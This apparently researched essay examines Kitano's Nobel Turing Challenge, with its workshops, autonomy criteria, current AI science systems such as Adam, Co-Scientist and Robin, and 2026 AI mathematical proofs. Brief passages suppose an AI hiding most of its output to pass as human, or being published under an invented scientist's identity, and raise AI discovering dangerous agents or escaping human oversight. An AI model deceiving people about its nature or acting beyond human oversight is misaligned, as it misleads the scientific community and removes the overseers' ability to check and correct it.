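In 2016 Kitano had contrasted his goal with the Turing test, because he wanted a machine that was better than people and saw little use in one that resembled them. Although the new name seems to reverse this, he had in mind the Feigenbaum test, a harder variant that Edward Feigenbaum, one of the creators of DENDRAL, proposed in 2003. In this test, experts question a computer and a leading specialist in their field, without knowing which is which, and try to tell them apart. Passing takes more than ordinary conversation, because the computer has to reason like one of the best people in the field.

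The 2021 paper leaves open whether an AI Scientist would be indistinguishable from a top scientist or would show a visibly different pattern of discoveries. In the Moonshot submission, Kitano gave a reason to expect a resemblance. If curiosity comes from experience, then AI systems with different research histories will become interested in different questions, as people do. He also thought that a single system with access to all information would not make major discoveries.

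The idea that the machine should be indistinguishable from a human scientist is hard to reconcile with exhaustive search. A machine that tested millions of hypotheses would produce far more results than any person could, and it would have to withhold most of them to pass as human. Kitano's argument for brute force is a better guide to what he wanted, and he describes the result as an "alternative form" of science. Whether the machine would resemble a human scientist is best read as a question the project might answer along the way.

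Kitano does think an AI could be disguised as a human scientist. Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, made a decisive contribution without anyone ever meeting or identifying him. A developer could invent a scientist, register an ORCID iD (the number that identifies an author across publications) and publish an AI's work under that name. Kitano would regard the challenge as practically achieved once the Nobel committee had to guard against confusion over whom it might be honouring.

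A committee's doubts about whether a scientist is real are a poor sign of success. They could arise before any AI had done Nobel-level work, and an AI could make a great discovery without raising them if its developers were open about it. Outsiders might not hear about the doubts anyway, because the Nobel Foundation keeps nominations and deliberations secret for 50 years.

### The workshops of 2022 and 2023

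After the paper appeared, Kitano's Systems Biology Institute and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), where he leads a research unit, organised a second series of workshops. The first took place on Zoom on 21–22 April 2022, and Kitano gave the opening talk, followed by King (OIST, *The 1st Workshop on Nobel Turing Challenge*, 2022). The next was in Kobe that November, and OIST's *The 2nd Workshop on Nobel Turing Challenge* again refers to discoveries that "may be worthy" of the prize. Carnegie Mellon University (2023) hosted another in July 2023, with tours of its automated laboratories.

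A follow-up to the London meeting took place at Rånäs Castle near Stockholm from 3 to 6 October 2023. In the meeting programme, published by the Swedish AI research programme WASP (2024), the organisers describe the field as "splintered" and propose a Nobel-Turing Federation modelled on the RoboCup Federation. The new federation would bring teams together, share equipment and coordinate funding across continents. The organisers also planned to discuss whether the challenge required artificial general intelligence and which smaller grand challenges could come first.

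Kitano had meanwhile spoken at the US National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* workshop, in a session that Gil moderated. According to the National Academies, the organising committee's task was to lay a foundation for an international grand challenge on the subject.

### The prize as a yardstick

An AI cannot win a Nobel Prize under the present rules because it is neither a person nor an institution. The organisers of the Stockholm workshop noted that Alfred Nobel's will refers to "persons". The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow at most three people to share a prize. They also allow awards to institutions, though only the Peace Prize has gone to any. In *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, Nello Cristianini, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, also counts legal personhood among the obstacles.

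A committee could instead honour the people who built or ran the system. Kitano says that intellectual property should stay with the researchers who run an AI Scientist, because they decide to use it, monitor its progress and are responsible for the outcome. If this reasoning holds for patents, it also supports giving those researchers the prize.

The date causes another problem, because committees usually wait until a discovery's importance is clear, and delays of twenty years or more are common. Kitano's two favourite examples had very different delays. Yamanaka published his first results on reprogramming cells in 2006 and received the prize in 2012, while Shirakawa and his colleagues reported their conducting plastic in 1977 and received it in 2000. To win by 2050, an AI would have to make its discovery by 2044 if the delay matched Yamanaka's, or by 2027 if it matched Shirakawa's.

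Kitano replies, as he did in 2016, that winning the prize is not the real aim. In the 2021 paper he calls it a symbol, meant to provoke inspiration and controversy. This answers the objections about eligibility and delay, but it also leaves the challenge without an independent judge of whether it has been met, which is a real loss for a project modelled on RoboCup.

One suggestion in the Stockholm programme was an annual prize for the AI system that had made the year's most important discovery. The challenge would be met when the winning work was recognised as at least equal to Nobel-winning research. Such a prize could attract money and attention, and comparing winners from year to year would give some idea of progress. But somebody would still have to decide when an AI's work had reached the Nobel standard.

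The organisers also raised a deeper difficulty, based on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's distinction between ordinary research, which solves problems within an accepted framework, and revolutions, which replace the framework. If Nobel-level work is revolutionary, a machine could become steadily better at ordinary research without getting any closer to the goal. Alternatively, they suggested, science may be more like chess, where programs improved gradually until they passed the best players. Kitano's example of Yamanaka supports the chess view, at least for some prizes, because Yamanaka won for a well-defined search.

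### Risk and the Stockholm Declaration

In 2016 Kitano worried mainly that civilisation might come to depend too heavily on AI. By 2021 he was also warning that an AI Scientist could make discoveries harmful to people and the planet. He wanted human experts to command and monitor it, and thought that greater autonomy might require strict ethical guidelines and enforcement. He wrote that the technology would ultimately affect national security at the highest level.

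Kitano traces the danger to the owner, since what a system discovers depends on how its owner uses it. This underestimates a risk in his own design, because he expects some institutions to let their systems freely explore hypotheses that no human would think of. A search that ignores the value of what it might find could turn up a dangerous pathogen or poison that nobody asked for. The monitors would then have to recognise it among a vast number of results, some of which they might not understand.

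Kitano was fairly optimistic about regulation. In OIST's *When robots become researchers*, he predicts international rules to stop people from using such systems to discover "something extremely harmful", once it is clear that the machines work. He also expects the systems to be quite expensive, which would make them easier to track as long as they stayed that way. But in 2019 he had told the Japanese government that the first country or company to build one would gain an overwhelming advantage, and urged Japan to make an all-out effort. Any government that believed him would have a strong reason to resist rules that slowed it down.

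Participants in the Stockholm workshop decided to prepare a declaration on the ethical use of AI in science. *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, whose listed signatories are King, Kitano, Teresa Scassa and Stefan Kramer, says they believe that even achievements worthy of a Nobel Prize can be fully automated by 2050. The signatories promise to be transparent and fair, respect privacy, and avoid bias and discrimination. They also commit to using AI for good, against problems such as climate change, disease and inequality, and recognise the need for oversight, accountability and safeguards against misuse.

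The declaration does not specify who should provide the oversight or name any research that the signatories would refuse to do. For the ethics session, the workshop's programme listed the development of dangerous biological or chemical agents and the loss of human oversight as concerns, along with the question of whether AI agents that interact autonomously can be controlled. The declaration mentions none of these. It also leaves out enforcement and national security, which Kitano had written about two years earlier.

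## How close AI has come to a discovery of Nobel rank

Kitano left the challenge without an independent judge of success. King, who helps to organise it, partly fills this gap with a list of criteria in his August 2026 survey. The system has to make a new and important discovery, and it has to contribute the decisive idea itself instead of retrieving it from the literature. Its developers have to document a high level of autonomy, and other researchers have to verify the result independently. The system also has to communicate the result and its limitations. It has to succeed on more than one problem, but it does not have to win an actual prize.

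He wants researchers to write down the question, the information available to the system and the human contributions before anyone knows the answer. He also wants them to log every human intervention and judge how much it mattered. Supplying a system's central idea makes it less autonomous, but replacing a bottle of reagent does not. King grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
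|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | All the scientific reasoning |
| 1 | One limited task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Several connected tasks, which may include proposing hypotheses | Select, approve and pass on information repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments and updates its model, within a fixed question | Set the objective and the permitted actions |
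| 4 | Runs a research programme in a broad field and sets its own subsidiary questions | Set the main goals, resources and ethical limits |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery itself |

King treats autonomy and importance as separate, so a level 3 system could make an important discovery and a level 5 system could produce trivial work. He does not say which level is high enough for the challenge, but Kitano's two goals of 2021 correspond roughly to levels 4 and 5. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) proposes a similar "Nobel-Turing Test" that a mixed team of people and AI could also pass. This test is stricter about the discovery, because the AI would have to find a foundational gap in knowledge by itself and cause a paradigm shift.

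### Adam and AlphaFold

Adam, the robot scientist that King's group built, looked for the yeast genes that code for certain enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biologists knew that yeast had these enzymes but not which genes coded for them. According to Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Adam took genes that code for the same enzymes in other organisms and looked for similar sequences in yeast. Each match was a hypothesis about which gene coded for an enzyme. To test it, Adam grew yeast that lacked the gene, with and without a chemical that should affect its growth if the hypothesis was right, and compared it with ordinary yeast. Adam could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days.

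Adam formed 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The group repeated three of the tests by hand and found evidence in the literature for another six conclusions. That evidence makes the six more credible but somewhat less new.

In one case, Adam's tests with 11 chemicals seemed to confirm that a gene coded for the enzyme glutaminase. The gene turned out to be part of a system that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same pattern of growth. Sparkes and colleagues count Adam's conclusion as an error, although the gene may do both jobs. Adam could not generate the alternative hypothesis because its model of yeast did not include such regulation. Kitano warned of this danger, that a system will never test a hypothesis it cannot generate.

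People had supplied the model, the search method and the type of experiment. Within those limits, Adam needed people only to maintain the equipment and replenish supplies, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*. This fits level 3 on King's scale. King calls Adam autonomous and Kitano does not, but they agree on which work it did and which work people did. Adam's discoveries filled small gaps in the knowledge of a well-studied organism, which is far from Nobel rank.

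AlphaFold has the opposite strengths. Google DeepMind's program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and its public database covers more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing AlphaFold. That year's physics prize went to pioneers of machine learning. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a reprint of a Nature article from October 2025, points out that both prizes honoured the science behind AI systems rather than discoveries by AI.

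The distinction is fair in AlphaFold's case. People chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success, and the program does not form explanations or revise them after an experiment, so it is no more than a level 1 system. It does show that a machine's output can matter enough for a Nobel Prize. The award came only three years after the main AlphaFold 2 paper of 2021, so a Nobel committee can act quickly when a result is easy to check and thousands of laboratories can use it.

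### Co-Scientist and Robin

Two systems described in Nature on 19 May 2026 are closer to Kitano's design because they read the biomedical literature and use it to propose hypotheses. Each divides the work among several AI agents built on large language models.

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a scientist's research goal. Some agents generate hypotheses and others criticise them. A tournament ranks the hypotheses, and another agent tries to improve them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, contrast this with "brute-force generation". Like AlphaGo, the system concentrates its computing power on the options it rates as promising, so its successes are evidence for selective rather than exhaustive search.

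Co-Scientist was tested in the laboratory on three problems, all chosen by people. One was to find existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists picked five drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated patients, but Co-Scientist proposed it for patients who had not yet been treated.

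The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this cancer. Experts chose three of the suggested drugs, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. In one line of leukaemia cells, it reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 in the non-leukaemic control cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to work on them would have affected the control cells more.

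The second problem was liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes how the geneticist Gary Peltz of Stanford University works on it with Co-Scientist. The system suggested targeting proteins that influence which genes are active, and experts selected three of its hypotheses. Researchers tested the matching drugs in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells, and one of these drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval for treating a cancer. The study tested 25 drugs in all, and *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025) reports that three drugs already known to counter fibrosis also worked.

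Microbiologists had already solved the third problem but had not published the answer. They had worked out how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among many species of bacteria. Co-Scientist was given a little background and within two days reached the same explanation, that the DNA uses the tails of various viruses that infect bacteria. This was a hard test because the system could not look the answer up. But researchers who know an answer also know which question leads to it, and King considers work on unsolved problems stronger evidence.

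Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rate the system's answers to 11 research questions that the experts had set. The answers averaged 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Co-Scientist did better than the other AI models in the comparison, but its scores are too low to suggest that it is close to a great discovery. However, the comparison used models from around the beginning of 2025, and the researchers expect newer ones to improve the results substantially.

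Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse in San Francisco, does more of the research, because it also analyses experimental data and uses the results to propose further experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, prompted the system with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The system reviewed 151 papers and proposed treating the disease by helping a layer of cells behind the retina engulf and clear debris. It also suggested a laboratory test for this ability. After a second review, of about 400 papers, it listed 30 drug candidates.

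Researchers tested the top five, using fluorescent beads instead of the test material Robin had suggested because the beads were easier to get. A compound called Y-27632 worked. Robin recommended studying how it affects gene activity, and that study pointed to a possible new drug target. Robin also proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which Japan has already approved for glaucoma, another eye disease.

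Robin's analysis showed that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis showed only a 1.75-fold increase. Both found an improvement, but a fourfold disagreement about the main result is a serious weakness in a system whose chief advance is interpreting its own data. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Robin's analysis depends heavily on prompts written by experts.

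*Robin* also describes ripasudil as a "novel treatment", which overstates a result in cultured cells. The version in Nature adds tests on cells taken directly from human retinas, according to Ghareeb (2026), a summary also called *Robin*. Nature Asia notes that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

Robin's idea was mainly a new combination of existing knowledge. One paper in its search had already reported that Y-27632 helps weak retinal cells clear debris, and Robin applied this to a disease for which nobody had proposed such drugs, according to its developers. Swanson had connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome in much the same way. Robin's developers concede in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the idea was no "move 37", the move with which AlphaGo astonished Go experts in 2016. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based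 science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls both systems' hypotheses "largely straightforward".

Both systems are at about level 2. People chose the disease, selected from the proposals and ran the experiments. Adam needed less help 17 years earlier, but it could work only on yeast genes, whereas Co-Scientist can take on almost any question a biologist can put into words. Progress since Adam has therefore been mostly in the range of questions a system can address, and nobody has yet combined that range with a robot laboratory that runs the experiments and feeds the results back to the AI.

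### The mathematics of autumn 2026

AI has come much closer to Nobel rank in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the speed of a fluid can become infinite under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof.

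On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

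Both problems were among the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize, so they are clearly important. If there were a Nobel Prize in mathematics, these proofs would be obvious candidates. They also meet King's demand for independent verification better than any of the biomedical results, and his criteria explicitly allow formal proof as evidence.

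The systems' autonomy is harder to judge. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This suggests that Claude did much of the work, but leaves open who had the decisive idea. OpenAI's agents seem to have worked with less guidance, but the credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. A record of the kind King recommends, made before the result was known, would help resolve such cases.

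People had also chosen both problems. That matters less in mathematics, where the great open questions are already stated exactly and recognized as important. A biologist who wants to understand Alzheimer's disease must first find a question that an experiment can answer. Neither proof would pass the test in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, because the AI did not find the gap in knowledge by itself.

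Mathematical proof also needs no laboratory, so thousands of agents can try approaches, discard the failures and build on whatever works. Even ten thousand copies of Robin would have had to wait for somebody to test the drugs on retinal cells. The proofs therefore leave Kitano's original goal of discoveries in biomedicine unmet.

Length is a further problem, since King also wants a discovery to improve human understanding. Reading 17 million lines at one line a second would take more than six months without a break. But a result that is too long for anyone to follow may later be made short enough. A version of about 76,000 lines appeared within five days, and Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks confirmed it too.

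### Forecasts and doubts

In his survey, King describes progress towards the 2050 goal as "ahead of schedule". He argues that AI can already do each part of scientific work, and that the main task left is to integrate the parts. But the milestones he lists have no dates, so it is unclear what schedule he means. He also writes that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. In the October 2025 article, he thought it almost certain that AI would become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and said the question was whether this would take 50 years or 10, a range of 2035 to 2075 that extends well past the deadline.

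Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, told Nature that AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. He considered materials science and diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's the most promising areas. The date is more plausible for materials, because researchers can make and measure a new material in weeks, while a treatment for Alzheimer's would need years of trials. King helps organise the challenge and Rodriques develops such AI systems, so both have a stake in the outcome.

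Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI gave the most concrete reason for doubt. His team tested 57 AI agents, which completed individual research tasks about 70% of the time but completed a whole project, from the idea to the final report, only 1% of the time. The compounding of failures across steps can account for much of this drop. If a project has 13 steps and an agent succeeds at each 70% of the time, it completes all of them about 1% of the time (0.7¹³). At 95% per step, the figure would be 51%. Real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows how a moderate gain in reliability could greatly increase the share of projects completed. Downey's figures are also more than a year old.

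Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubted that models without experience of the world could ask fresh questions. The article gives the example of a model that could predict a planet's orbit but had not learned the physical laws behind it. Gil thought that a Nobel-worthy AI would need to evaluate and revise its own reasoning, and that such discoveries would remain distant if large language models continued to dominate research. The 2026 proofs weaken these doubts in their general form, since they show that AI can go well beyond what people already know. They provide less evidence about whether it can judge which questions about cells or patients are worth asking.

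The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett question whether scientists should pursue the goal at all. They fear that researchers who rely on AI will "produce more but understand less". Messeri adds that AI is taking over work that junior scientists would otherwise learn from.

Nobel laureates disagree as well. Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, interviewed several that July at their annual meeting with young scientists in Lindau, Germany. Michael Levitt, a 2013 laureate in chemistry, said that AI had progressed from a junior assistant's level to a colleague's, and expected robots to do all experiments within ten years. Craig Mello, a 2006 laureate in medicine, thought AI might eventually run whole research programmes without people.

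Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, had the most specific evidence. His group gave ChatGPT a page and a half about its work on crystals. Most of ChatGPT's suggestions were obvious, but a few would never have occurred to the researchers. After three rounds of experiments over two weeks, they had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported before. Such work used to take years. Yaghi nevertheless does not expect AI to matter more than people in Nobel-winning research during his lifetime.

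Yaghi also says that asking the right questions will become harder than finding answers. Kitano predicted almost the reverse, but he was referring to choosing which hypotheses to test, whereas Yaghi meant choosing results that could change society. Stefan Hell, a 2014 chemistry laureate, makes a similar point about recognising a finding's value. He compares an AI without human guidance to the Vikings, who reached America long before Columbus but whose reports changed nothing.

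Walter Gilbert, who won the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, worries that models learn from papers with errors and invented results, and that researchers who follow their suggestions will converge on the same questions. He says big discoveries come from experiments that turn up something unexpected. This is a good objection to systems like Robin, which look for what the literature already implies, but a weaker one to Kitano's original plan, which included experiments with no basis in theory.

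The 2026 medicine prize illustrates Gilbert's point. Karl Deisseroth, Georg Nagel and Peter Hegemann won it for optogenetics, which controls nerve cells with light. It uses proteins that biologists found while studying how a single-celled alga responds to light. In *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (Geo News, 6 December 2026), Nagel says that people have to interpret AI's answers and check whether they are true. Deisseroth is more hopeful about results that nobody yet understands. He says that once scientists know something is understandable, they can take the time to understand it.

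Human checking also has drawbacks, however. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, involving them often made the results worse. Few of those experiments resembled biomedical research, but they suggest that independent replication would be a more useful safeguard than having a scientist approve each step.
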